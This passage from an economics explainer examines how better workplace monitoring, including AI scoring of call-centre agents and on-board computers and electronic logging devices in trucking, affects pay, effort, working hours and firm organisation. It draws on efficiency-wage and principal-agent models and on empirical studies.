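No worker in Acemoglu and Newman's model shirks, before or after monitoring improves, so better monitoring can't raise output per worker and its only use is to lower pay. A call centre where agents do skip identity checks could gain from catching them, and so could its customers. Acemoglu and Newman also assume that managers do nothing except monitor, which they call an extreme assumption. Recorded calls can be useful for training as well.

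The comparisons in the table also hold employment fixed. In Acemoglu and Newman's model, firms can hire more people when labour gets cheaper, and the extra hires add to total surplus whenever they produce more than their effort and monitoring cost. In the example with a 40-cent price and no outside option, lifting the cap cuts the firm's cost per worker by 31 percent, from $20.40 to $14. Employment would have to grow by about the same percentage to make up for the waste. How likely that is depends on the industry and on how many people are out of work.

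Workers' dislike of being watched makes the loss from extra monitoring larger. Suppose each unit of monitoring bothers a worker as much as losing 20 cents. Going from one unit to five then reduces total surplus by $2.40 instead of $1.60, because the worker bears another 80 cents of discomfort. The firm can ignore this discomfort while the job is still better than the worker's alternative, since the dislike is the same whether or not the worker shirks. Once the outside option sets the wage, the firm must either pay workers for putting up with the monitoring or do less of it, provided that applicants know about the monitoring before they accept the job.

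Monitoring may also make people work less. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort once it passed a certain threshold. Monitoring beyond that threshold harms the firm as well as the worker, so a firm that notices the effect will stop before reaching it.

Acemoglu and Newman assume that monitors never accuse an honest worker. If they do so with probability *f*, the wage that deters shirking rises to e/(q − f), because honest workers sometimes lose their pay too. With the call-scoring error rate of 13 percent, a firm that relied on a single scored call would have q = 0.87 and f = 0.13. It would need to pay $13.51, compared with $11.49 if there were no false accusations. Errors therefore limit how far cheap monitoring can push wages down, although firms can reduce errors by judging workers on many calls.

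### Wage floors as a brake on monitoring

A minimum wage or a union contract can hold pay above the level firms would choose. In Acemoglu and Newman's model, firms respond by monitoring less, because workers who earn more need less watching. Labour still costs more overall, so firms hire fewer people. Total surplus can still rise if the savings on monitoring exceed the losses from lower employment.

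In the example with monitoring at $10 a unit, a pay floor of $25 raises pay by $5 but cuts monitoring spending from $10 to $6.67. The savings offset two thirds of the raise, so the cost of a worker rises by less than 6 percent. Total surplus rises unless employment falls by about a quarter, which would be a very large response to such a small cost increase.

Cheap monitoring weakens the argument that a wage floor is worthwhile because it saves monitoring costs. At 10 cents a unit, the firm pays $11 and spends only $1 on monitoring, so a floor can save little. A floor again set 25 percent above the firm's chosen wage raises pay by $2.75 and saves 73 cents of monitoring, so the cost of a worker rises by 17 percent. A fall in employment of about a quarter becomes much more plausible. A wage floor can still protect workers' pay from near-free monitoring, but savings on monitoring can't be its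 main justification.

The most direct evidence that wage floors reduce supervision comes from British care homes. Georgiadis (2013), in *Efficiency Wages and the Economic Effects of the Minimum Wage*, used surveys of homes from before and after Britain introduced its national minimum wage in April 1999, at £3.60 an hour for adults. Some homes had to raise pay a lot and others hardly at all, so Georgiadis could compare how their staffing changed. Where the minimum wage raised non-managerial pay by 1 percent, managers per worker fell by 2.38 percent and managers' hours per worker by 1.85 percent. Managers' own pay did not change systematically. Because managers and care staff can partly do each other's jobs, more expensive care staff should have led homes to use more managers, which suggests that the true effect on supervision was larger than these figures.

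The drop is surprisingly large, and Georgiadis had no data on the quality of care to check whether the homes managed as well with less supervision. Only about a fifth of homes answered each survey. In an earlier paper on the same sector, Georgiadis found the trade-off for 1999 but not for the 2001 minimum wage increase.

Supervision did not fall when minimum wages rose at an American retail chain with more than 2,000 stores. *Minimum Wage and Individual Worker Productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and Persico, 2021) studied the chain's salespeople by comparing stores on either side of state, county and city borders as 70 minimum wage increases took effect between 2012 and 2015. The number of supervisors per worker rose slightly, but by an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

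The effect of a higher minimum wage also depended on supervision. A $1 increase raised sales per hour by 6.6 percent in stores with enough supervisors, but cut them by 9.4 percent in stores in the bottom quarter for supervisors per worker. These salespeople earn commission, so they gain less from selling more when the minimum wage rises, and without much supervision they have little reason to keep trying. In Acemoglu and Newman's model, workers make either full effort or none, so a firm can use a higher wage only to save on monitoring. When effort can vary, a firm may prefer to keep its supervisors and get more work from better-paid staff.

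Acemoglu and Newman report that between 1973 and 1995, the number of managers per worker rose quickly in the United States and Canada but stayed flat or rose only slightly in Italy, Spain, Japan and Norway. They suggest that minimum wages, unions and unemployment benefits kept European pay high, so firms there needed fewer managers. In the United States, the pay of unskilled and production workers fell by as much as 30 percent, which weakened their incentive to work hard, and firms made up for this with more supervision.

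Acemoglu and Newman warn that countries may define managers differently, which is a serious problem. *Work organisation and comparative historical statistics* (Vernon, 2001) concludes that the International Labour Organization figures they used can't show how work is organised in different countries. In Vernon's tables, managers' share of Canadian jobs outside farming roughly halved between 1970 and 1980, from 10.6 to 5.4 percent, and then jumped to 13 percent by 1990. Management itself is unlikely to have changed that fast. Norway's share rose by 3.4 percentage points between 1975 and 1995, almost exactly as much as the American share. The classification also counts first-line supervisors, who do most of the monitoring, with the workers they supervise. The figures are therefore weak evidence on whether wage floors reduced monitoring.

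More recent data on pay avoid some of these problems. *The rise in the supervisory wage gap in Western Europe* (Rabensteiner and Guschanski, 2026) found that the pay gap between supervisors and the workers they supervise grew by 6 to 7 percentage points across 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The movement of more able people into supervisory jobs explains only about a fifth of the increase. The gap grew more where firms used more digital monitoring tools, where there was more outsourcing and offshoring, and where national wage bargaining became less coordinated. This fits the idea that monitoring lowers the pay of monitored workers and that wage-setting institutions support it. But these are associations, and they concern relative pay, so they don't show whether stronger wage floors led firms to monitor less.

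## How do pay schemes and working hours change when effort is easier to measure?

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers earn the same wage however much they produce, and only the threat of dismissal keeps them working. Many employers also pay for results, through commissions, bonuses or piece rates. A salesperson on commission has a reason to work hard even when unsupervised, but sales also depend on luck, so the pay is risky. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this trade-off with a *linear contract*, which pays a fixed amount plus a constant share of measured output. They had shown earlier that, under certain assumptions, no more complicated contract does better.

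### How large a share to pay

Suppose a worker's effort adds output worth *t* dollars and imposes a burden on the worker equivalent to *ct*²/2 dollars, where a higher *c* means the burden rises faster with output. The employer measures *t* with an error of variance *σ²* and pays the worker a share *β* of the measured value. The worker increases effort until the next dollar of output would add *β* dollars to the burden, at *t* = *β*/*c*.

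A larger share buys more effort but also puts more of the measurement error into the worker's pay. A worker who dislikes risk will want ρβ²σ²/2 in compensation, where *ρ* is the strength of the dislike. The firm has to cover that, so it chooses the share that makes output minus the costs of effort and risk as large as possible:

β = 1/(1 + ρcσ²).

The surplus from the extra effort is then β/(2c). Suppose ρ = 2 and c = 1, with money in units of $100 a day. If better monitoring cuts σ² from 2 to 0.25, the standard deviation of the error falls from $141 a day to $50. The table gives the results, rounded to the dollar.

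| Per day | σ² = 2 | σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's share of measured output (β) | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Output from the extra effort | $20 | $67 |
| Cost of that effort to the worker | $2 | $22 |
| Cost of the risk to the worker | $8 | $11 |
| Surplus | $10 | $33 |

The worker's average pay goes up by $23 a day, but the whole increase compensates for harder work and riskier pay, so the worker is exactly as well off as before. The compensation for risk rises even though the measurements are more precise, because the firm ties much more of the pay to them. Comparing wages alone would wrongly suggest that the worker had gained from better monitoring.

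The firm keeps the whole surplus in this example because it can adjust the fixed part of pay, which falls from $6 a day above the worker's outside option to $11 below it. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, the fixed part doesn't affect effort and only divides the surplus between the two sides. If firms compete hard for workers, they will bid up the fixed part, and the $33 will go to the workers instead.

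### Duties that nobody measures

Most jobs involve several duties, and an employer can rarely measure all of them. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed this as a problem of *multitasking*, in which a reward for one duty draws the worker's attention away from the others.

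A homeowner who hires a builder for a renovation can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the builder can shift attention freely between these things, any bonus for punctuality will lead the builder to focus only on that. When the unmeasured part of the job is essential, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk at all. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks.

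Duties usually compete for attention less completely than that. Suppose a call-centre agent has to get through calls and also treat callers well, and that the two are equally valuable. Let *k* be how much effort on one duty adds to the burden of the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it adds to its own). If the employer can measure only the number of calls, and *c* is still 1, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best share becomes

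β = (1 − k)/(1 + ρσ²(1 − k²)).

With the precise measurement from the table, the best share is 0.67 if the duties don't compete. It falls to 0.36 if *k* is 0.5 and to zero if *k* is 1. Measuring calls more precisely doesn't help much, because at *k* = 0.5 the share can't go above 0.5 even with no error. If the employer can also measure how well the agent treats callers, with the same precision, the best share at that *k* is 0.57 for each duty.

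Phone systems have counted calls for decades, so in a call centre AI mainly adds a measure of service quality. A language model can score courtesy and helpful advice from a transcript, and Holmstrom and Milgrom used both as examples of what nobody can measure. In theory this should ease the multitasking problem and make performance pay more attractive in jobs that now pay a flat wage. It should also weaken one reason for splitting up jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, but this separation achieves less when fewer tasks are hard to measure.

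Better measurement might give some workers more freedom. Employers who can't measure performance well tend to restrict what people do during working hours instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore expect a salesperson on commission to have more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed salary, and expect people who work from home to have more of their pay depend on performance. An employer with reliable performance scores would have less reason to care when or where people work, although it could also use the scores while keeping its existing restrictions.

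AI scoring will probably not remove the multitasking problem. A call-center agent's courtesy score has errors, and it may depend more on whether the agent said the right words than on whether the caller got help. Other duties, such as helping a new colleague or telling a manager that the same fault keeps coming up, will remain unmeasured. If pay depends heavily on scored calls, the agent has less reason to do these things and more reason to game the score.

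### Targets that rise with results

Performance pay often starts above a target, and a worker who beats this year's target may face a higher one next year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Suppose the worker keeps 67 cents of each dollar above the target, and the employer sets next year's target equal to this year's result. An extra dollar of output then earns the worker 67 cents this year and costs 67 cents next year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the worker gains only 3 cents, so a seemingly generous scheme gives almost no reason to try harder. Employers can avoid this by promising to leave targets alone, but the promise is hard to believe when their records show that the target was easy.

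Monitoring could make the ratchet effect stronger or weaker. Detailed records show an employer how much each person can do, which makes it more tempting to raise the target. But if software also tracks how hard people work, workers can't easily hold back to keep the target low, and the employer can demand the faster pace directly. Workers may then end up working harder for the same pay unless they can find a better job elsewhere.

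Software that scores everyone also makes it easy to base targets on a group's average. In a team of 50, one person's extra dollar raises next year's target by 2 cents, so that person keeps about 65 of the 67 cents. Each worker then has good reason to work harder, but when they all do, the target rises for everyone.

### Working hours after 2020

The linear contract implies that people will work harder when employers can measure effort more precisely. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI and the Extended Workday*, using working hours as a proxy for effort. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which each person reports what they did on one day in 15-minute intervals, and multiplied that day's working hours by seven to get a weekly figure.

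When work suddenly moved home in 2020, many employers adopted software to monitor people there. Jiang and colleagues used this shift to test whether working hours grew more after 2020 in occupations more exposed to AI surveillance. They ranked 65 occupations that people could do remotely by exposure, and controlled for lasting differences between occupations and for yearly changes in each state and industry. The sample has 10,238 diaries from employees between 2015 and 2023.

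Weekly hours rose by 2.2 more in an occupation three quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.2 hours. The increase was similar for technology that directs workers and technology that evaluates them. For technology that disciplines them, it was somewhat smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

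Self-employed people have no employer to monitor them, so surveillance should not lengthen their hours. As expected, Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect among them, but this check is weak because it uses only 644 diaries. The estimate is about half an hour a week, with a margin of error of roughly 20 hours in either direction, so the true effect could be several times larger than the one for employees.

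A bigger weakness is that nobody measured how much monitoring these workers faced. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, score about 19,000 job tasks for how much AI *could* help an employer direct, evaluate and discipline the worker. Travel agents, credit analysts and bookkeepers ranked near the top of all occupations, and dancers and clergy near the bottom. The ranking may mostly reflect how much routine computer work a job involves, and hours in such jobs could have changed after 2020 for other reasons.

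Longer hours also don't necessarily mean more effort. Time online is one of the easiest things for software to record, and the European survey of digital monitoring found that employers mostly track working hours and when workers enter and leave. If employers reward what they can record, multitasking theory suggests that people will stay logged in longer, whether or not they get more done.

The linear contract also implies that employers pay for the extra effort, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how pay changed with exposure to surveillance. Their wage result is for occupations where AI complements workers by making their work more productive instead of replacing it. Hourly pay was about 0.34 percent higher for each step up a 100-point ranking of complementarity, but the difference fell to 0.05 percent when they compared each occupation with itself over time.

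Jiang and colleagues also looked at 2.6 million employee reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, this time using exposure to AI in general. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with about $800 more in annual salary, but also with ratings that were 0.026 points lower for overall satisfaction and 0.025 lower for work-life balance, on a five-point scale. Complaints about surveillance were about 9 percent more common. The drop in ratings is tiny, but it fits the linear contract's prediction that pay can rise without making workers better off.

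Competition for labour seems to affect hours, as the theory suggests. The same move up the complementarity ranking was associated with about 2 more hours a week in most places, but with slightly fewer hours where vacancies were most plentiful relative to jobs. In the simplest linear contract, a better outside option raises pay without affecting effort, and it shortens the working day if people want more free time as they become better off. The hours comparison is about AI that makes workers more productive, so it is only indirect evidence on monitoring.

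### AI as a tool and AI as a monitor

The study's results for AI tools make the surveillance result harder to interpret. In the year after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, weekly work time rose 3.75 hours more in occupations with high exposure to generative AI than in those with low exposure. Many jobs that are easy to monitor are also easy to do with AI's help, and the surveillance estimate doesn't control for exposure to AI tools. Some of the 2.2 hours could come from workers using AI rather than from employers watching them.

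AI tools can also make effort harder to motivate. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. A worker with a chatbot can produce an acceptable report in minutes, while checking every claim in it still takes hours. Workers are then more tempted to do only passable work, so the firm has to pay more to get careful work.

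In their model, a worker chooses between high effort, which always produces a good result, and low effort, which produces one with probability *p*. The firm sees only the result, and it can't fine the worker for a bad one. To get high effort, it has to pay at least

w = (cost of high effort − cost of low effort)/(1 − p)

for a good result and nothing for a bad one. The job must also be worth taking.

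Suppose a good result is worth $40 an hour, low effort still produces one with probability *p* = 0.75, and the worker could get $8 elsewhere. Without AI, high effort costs the worker $10 and low effort $5, so the firm pays $20 for high effort. An AI tool cuts these costs to $9 and $3. The wage needed for high effort rises to $24, even though the work has become easier. The firm does better by accepting low effort and paying $11, just enough to get someone to take the job. Fahn and colleagues call this a "bad job".

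| | Effort | Hourly wage | Firm's profit | Worker's pay minus effort cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | High | $20 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| AI tool | Low | $11 | $19 | $8 | $27 |
| AI monitor | High | $18 | $22 | $8 | $30 |
| AI tool and AI monitor | High | $17 | $23 | $8 | $31 |

Without a monitor, the tool leaves both the worker and the firm worse off. The firm may be unable to prevent this, because a worker on a given contract always gains from using the tool and can often do so unnoticed. The two rows with a monitor assume that the firm can see effort and write it into the contract, a case that Fahn and colleagues use as a benchmark. If there is no tool, the monitor moves $2 from the worker to the firm and adds no total value, much like the monitoring in Acemoglu and Newman's model. If there is a tool, the monitor preserves the high-effort job and $4 of total value, but the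 worker gets none of that $4.

A better outside option can also restore the high-effort job. In the example with the tool and no monitor, the firm returns to high effort once the worker could get more than $11 elsewhere. It then pays $24, which leaves the worker with $15 after the cost of effort. Fahn and colleagues argue that stronger unemployment benefits or more competition for workers could therefore raise efficiency as well as pay. When they add job search to the model, the shift to bad jobs can reinforce itself, because unemployment becomes less attractive as a route to a better job when jobs offer no rents. They present no data, and the result depends on their assumption that AI helps more with passable work than with careful work.

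Other recent models give similar results for people who check AI's output. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox (2026)* cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating workers who can submit an AI's answer without looking at it can become rapidly more expensive as the AI gets more accurate. Suppose checking an answer costs the worker $1 and always catches errors, and the employer pays a bonus only for correct answers. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, a $5 bonus makes checking worthwhile. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time, the bonus has to be $50. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes (2026)*, a better but still unreliable AI can lower productivity for some kinds of work, because people cut their own effort by more than the AI adds. Once the AI passes a certain level of ability, further improvement raises productivity again.

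AI tools may also undermine AI monitoring. A polite, well-organised email used to be evidence of effort, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds. In the linear contract, this means a larger *σ²* for any score based on written work, so the best share of pay to tie to that score falls. Scores for live phone calls should remain more reliable as long as the worker does the talking. Finished text no longer shows how carefully a worker checked it, so an employer who wants to reward checking would have to record how the worker handled the draft, such as how long it stayed open and what changed.

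## What did on-board computers do to trucking?

American trucking companies went through a similar change around 1990, when on-board computers began recording how drivers drove. Economists have since measured the effects on mileage, fuel use and truck ownership, but they know much less about the effect on drivers' pay.

### The driver, the dispatcher and the two devices

A *shipper* is a business with goods to move, and a *carrier* is a business or department that moves them by truck. The carrier's *dispatcher* takes orders, decides which truck carries what, and looks for *backhauls*, which are loads for the trip home. Most shippers need a truck in one direction only, so a truck that takes goods from Chicago to St. Louis returns empty unless the dispatcher finds someone with goods going the other way. Dispatchers often arrange the backhaul only around the time the truck arrives, because shippers'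 needs are hard to predict more than a few hours ahead.

Carriers usually pay long-haul drivers by the mile, by the loaded mile or by a share of the load's revenue. This gives drivers a strong reason to cover distance but little reason to look after the engine. It also makes some loads unattractive, such as those that go into a congested city or involve a long wait. The dispatcher then has to persuade a driver to take them, perhaps by promising a better load next time or offering extra money.

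Trip recorders and *tracking systems*, which also report a truck's live location, both came onto the market in the late 1980s. A carrier can read a trip recorder's log only after the truck returns to base, which is too late for the dispatcher to use it in planning that truck's loads. A tracking system sends its data immediately and carries messages between driver and dispatcher. Without one, a driver more than about 25 miles away was out of radio range and had to stop every three or four hours to phone the office. If a good load came up between calls, the dispatcher had to wait for the driver to phone.

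Trip recorders can improve drivers' incentives, while tracking systems can also improve the matching of trucks to loads. *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies* (Hubbard 2000) uses this difference to infer why carriers bought each device. Monitoring drivers was worth most where drivers had a lot to gain from behaving in ways the carrier didn't want, where their effort mattered most, and where carriers wanted to prove to insurers how their drivers behaved. Better matching mattered relatively more where dispatchers had the most freedom to choose among loads.

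Many shippers run their own trucks, and these fleets had fewer tracking systems, since they have less use for a system that helps find other shippers' loads. Baker and Hubbard report in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* that in 1992, 5.8 percent of shippers' own trucks had tracking systems, compared with 15.4 percent of for-hire carriers' trucks. Trip recorders were more common on shippers' own trucks, at 8.8 percent versus 6.5 percent. The two products later merged. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, nearly all on-board computers also handle communications.

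### What better dispatching was worth

The US Census Bureau used to survey the owners of a random sample of trucks every five years, asking how each truck was equipped and what it did. Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, used these surveys to test whether trucks with on-board computers covered more *loaded miles*, meaning miles driven with cargo.

In 1997, trucks with tracking systems typically covered more than twice as many loaded miles as trucks with no computer. Most of that gap arose because carriers put the systems mainly on newer trucks that made long trips. To find the effect of the systems themselves, Hubbard had to separate how much a truck did while working from how often it worked. The survey recorded only how many weeks a truck was in use, so a week with one shift counted the same as a week with six.

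Hubbard used the truck's age to get around this. An old truck can cover about as many miles in a shift as a new one, but carriers send it out less often. The difference in yearly mileage between old and new trucks therefore shows how many extra shifts come with each extra week of use. If new trucks cover more miles per shift, this method understates the benefit of the computers.

After this correction, trucks with tracking systems covered 12.7 percent more loaded miles for the same time in use. That is about 8,200 more miles a year, or five fewer empty or idle hours in a 40-hour week. Trip recorders alone added 2.3 percent, which is within the margin of error. The extra miles therefore seem to have come from better dispatching rather than closer supervision, which makes sense because the drivers' pay already depended on distance.

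About a quarter of tractor-trailers had tracking systems in 1997, so the gain across the industry was 3.3 percent. Hubbard valued this at roughly $16 billion a year in a $486 billion industry. The estimate leaves out the cost of running the extra loaded miles, but also the benefit to shippers of knowing when a truck will arrive. The most popular system cost about $100 per truck per month, less than 1 percent of the cost of running a truck. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from the 15 percent of the fleet that had tracking systems and pulled ordinary vans on trips of more than 50 miles.

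The same method finds no gain in the 1992 survey. Hubbard suggests that dispatchers needed time to learn how to use the information, and that better software, such as programs that showed trucks on a map, came later. Studies of AI monitoring that look only at the first year or two could miss gains for the same reason. The 1992 result also makes it less likely that well-run carriers bought the systems first, because their advantage should have been visible then. But the surveys don't identify the trucks' owners, so Hubbard could not rule out that well-run carriers adopted the systems between 1992 and 1997.

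### Why fewer drivers owned their trucks

An *owner-operator* owns the truck, and a *company driver* drives one that belongs to a carrier or shipper. Baker and Hubbard explain the choice between them as a trade-off. Owner-operators pay for the wear that careless driving causes, so they have good reason to drive well. But they also decide where the truck goes, which gives them a strong bargaining position when the dispatcher wants them to take a load. They can drive off, while a company driver who quits far from home has to find another way back.

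This bargaining is inefficient even when the two sides agree. Drivers spend time looking for other loads so they can hold out for better terms, and dispatchers put less effort into arranging loads that the driver may refuse. Carriers can't solve the problem by letting drivers own the trucks while keeping control of how the trucks are used, because a carrier that didn't pay for the engine would assign loads that wear it out.

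An example with invented figures shows why better monitoring could end driver ownership of trucks without changing the work on the road. Suppose careless driving costs $3,000 a year if the carrier owns the truck, and haggling over loads costs $2,000 a year if the driver owns it. Driver ownership is then $1,000 cheaper. If a $500 trip recorder cuts the cost of careless driving to $1,000 a year, carrier ownership costs $1,500 in the first year, including the recorder, and becomes the cheaper arrangement.

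The theory also implies that owner-operators should be more common on long trips, where drivers have more opportunity to speed and then rest, and on trucks that usually come home empty, where there is no return load to bargain over. Baker and Hubbard found both patterns in Census surveys covering 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. In 1987, owner-operators drove 18.1 percent of trucks with dump, grain, livestock or logging trailers, which rarely carry return loads, and 14.0 percent of other trucks.

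| How far from base the truck usually worked | Owner-operators' share, 1987 | Owner-operators' share, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50–200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All distances | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Almost no trucks had on-board computers in 1987, but about 19 percent did in 1992. Over the same five years, the owner-operators' share of tractor-trailers fell by about 30 percent. In the 1992 data, a truck with a computer had a 96 percent chance of having a company driver, compared with 85 percent for a similar truck without one. Carriers have more reason to monitor company drivers and would have put computers on company trucks anyway, so this 11-point gap doesn't show that computers changed who owned the trucks.

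A better test is to compare changes over time. The surveys did not follow the same trucks, so Baker and Hubbard sorted trucks into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans by trucks based in California. They checked whether the share of trucks driven by owner-operators fell more in segments where more trucks got computers. Comparing changes removes the effect of any lasting difference between segments, such as drivers in one segment always having been harder to manage.

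The main estimates use 426 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years. Baker and Hubbard also ran versions on all 3,676 segments, adjusting the figures for small segments toward the average. In another version, they used only the part of computer adoption that cargo type predicts. Petroleum carriers, for example, have reasons to buy computers that are unrelated to who owns the truck, such as satisfying insurers.

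| Method | Segments | Fall in owner-operators' share when adoption goes from 0 to 20 percent | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in odds | 426 | 8% | Yes |
| Change in odds, adjusted for small segments | 3,676 | 13% | Yes |
| Change in odds, adoption predicted from cargo | Either set | about 16% | Yes |
| Change in raw share | 426 | about 6% | No |
| Change in raw share | 3,676 | about 3% | No |

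Baker and Hubbard conclude from the top three rows that computers account for between a quarter and half of the decline in owner-operators. The bottom two rows, from an appendix, are weaker. Nearly half of the 3,676 segments had no owner-operators in either year, so the share there could not fall, which pushes the estimate toward zero. The raw share also treats a drop from 10 to 5 percent the same as a drop from 55 to 50 percent, although the first halves the number of owner-operators.

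These are good reasons to prefer the odds, but the main estimate then rests on 426 segments that contain about a third of the trucks. Even in those segments, the raw shares give a result no larger than its standard error. On trips under 50 miles, most of the estimates have the wrong sign, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to grouping trucks that do quite different work. Computers probably did reduce driver ownership on long hauls, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

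The link was stronger on long hauls than on medium ones, as the theory predicts, though not in every version of the estimates. It was also stronger for trucks that could expect return loads, but when Baker and Hubbard use only the adoption predicted from cargo, the estimates of that difference are too imprecise to support any conclusion.

The other test was whether company drivers drove better when a computer was recording them. The surveys reported each truck's fuel economy, which improves when drivers keep a steady, moderate speed. On long hauls, company drivers with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without, after adjusting for the truck's make, age, weight and other features. Part of this could come from better maintenance, since the recorders also help mechanics. Owner-operators get the maintenance benefit too, but they already have a reason to drive carefully.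 Their trucks gained only 0.13 miles per gallon.

Baker and Hubbard use the difference of 0.16 miles per gallon as their estimate of the effect on driving. That is about what an aerodynamic hood adds. For a truck that covered 100,000 miles a year with fuel at $1 a gallon, it was worth $620 a year, which would have paid for a $500 recorder within a year. The estimate is rough because few owner-operators had recorders. There is no such difference for tracking systems.

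Company drivers without computers got the same fuel economy on long hauls as owner-operators. This does not fit well with the theory that carriers let drivers own trucks because company drivers drive carelessly. Carriers may have put computers where driving was worst, or kept company drivers for trips where careless driving mattered least. Careless driving may also cost more in engine wear than in fuel, which the surveys would not show.

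### Shippers' own trucks or hired ones

Baker and Hubbard's earlier study (2003) examined a different ownership question, whether a shipper uses its own trucks or hires a carrier. It added data from the 1997 survey and found that the two capabilities of on-board computers had opposite effects on this choice.

Drivers in shippers' own fleets often have other duties, such as unloading groceries, sorting them and putting them in the customer's storeroom. A driver can take it easy while unloading and make up the time by speeding, which is a multitasking problem of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom described. A trip recorder shows how long the truck spent at each stop, which makes a broad job easier to manage. Such jobs suit a shipper's own fleet better than a hired carrier, which needs to know when the truck will be free for its next load. Dispatchers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict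 the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but needed a window of two to three hours when the driver had a lot to do.

Live location and messaging help with finding loads. Hired carriers have the most to gain from this because they own the trucks, know many shippers, and keep much of the profit from a good match. Baker and Hubbard therefore expected trip recorders to favour shippers' own fleets and tracking to favour hired carriers.

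They found this pattern in 2,773 segments. Where trip-recorder adoption was 20 percentage points higher, the share of trucks in shippers' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. Replacing recorders with tracking systems on 20 percent of trucks moved about 3 points of the market to hired carriers. Recorders had this effect only for cargo that drivers can usefully handle, especially food and mixed goods. The effect was close to zero for lumber, machinery and other bulky cargo, which supports the explanation based on drivers' jobs.

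The share of tractor-trailers in shippers' own fleets rose from 50.1 percent in 1987 to 54.6 percent in 1992, while recorders were spreading, and fell to 51.7 percent in 1997, after many carriers had bought tracking systems. Baker and Hubbard's simplest estimate is that computers account for about one percentage point of the 2.9-point fall. Another of their estimates is much larger, but they put little weight on it because it is so imprecise.

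In trucking, one feature of on-board computers led to larger firms and another led to more outsourcing. This matters for predictions about how AI will affect the boundaries of firms, because software that scores workers often also helps to schedule them.

### The electronic logging mandate

The government decided on trucking's next round of monitoring. Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since the 1930s, and the current limit is 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Drivers, employers and customers have all got around the limits whenever money was at stake, Levinson writes in *'Data Driven' Review*, a review of a book about the surveillance of truckers.

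In 2015, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety in the United States, issued the rule that replaced the logbooks, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*. From December 18, 2017, nearly all long-distance trucks had to carry an *electronic logging device*, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Strict enforcement began on April 1, 2018. The government expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

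Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the federal rule requiring monitoring devices in trucks. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, they used data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The researchers compared smaller carriers with eight of these large ones to separate the rule's effects from changes that affected all carriers at the same time.

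Compliance with the hours rules improved a great deal. Carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' article for the trade publication MHL News, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36 percent soon after the electronic logging mandate took effect and by more than 50 percent under strict enforcement. According to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices* (2023), violations of the hours rules appear in 0.68 percent of driver inspections since April 2018, compared with 1.19 percent in December 2017. Some cheating continues, and false records of working time are still among the five violations that inspectors cite most often, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

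Drivers also seem to have driven more dangerously. Single-truck carriers had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, tailgating and frequent lane changes. Crashes among small carriers did not fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they rose by 9 percent among carriers with two to 20 trucks. Criminologists call it *offence displacement* when people who can no longer break one rule break another instead.

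Drivers paid by the mile have a reason to speed up when a device holds them to the legal limit on hours. A driver who used to drive for 12.5 hours at 60 miles an hour covered 750 miles. At the same speed, he covers only 660 miles in the legal 11 hours, and to make up the difference he has to average 68 miles an hour. The device records his hours precisely, but only an occasional police officer or inspector sees his speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this response when an employer, or here a regulator, starts to measure one part of a job and leaves pay tied to another.

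The increase in unsafe driving is less certain than the improvement in compliance. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, says that speeding violations fell sharply across the industry. He compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after. This doesn't refute Scott and colleagues, because the comparison has no control group and more than three of the "before" months came after the devices became compulsory. But their result depends on whether eight very large carriers are a fair benchmark for people who own one truck. Demand for trucking was unusually strong in 2018, and if small carriers responded to it more, they might have driven faster and crashed more often even without the devices.

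Big and small carriers still disagree about the rule. FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours* reports that the American Trucking Associations asked the government to keep it, while the owner-operators' association argued that its costs outweigh its benefits. Competition, as well as safety, may explain the split. Large carriers already had the devices, so the rule cost them little and stopped small competitors from winning business by driving illegal hours.

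### Cameras in the cab

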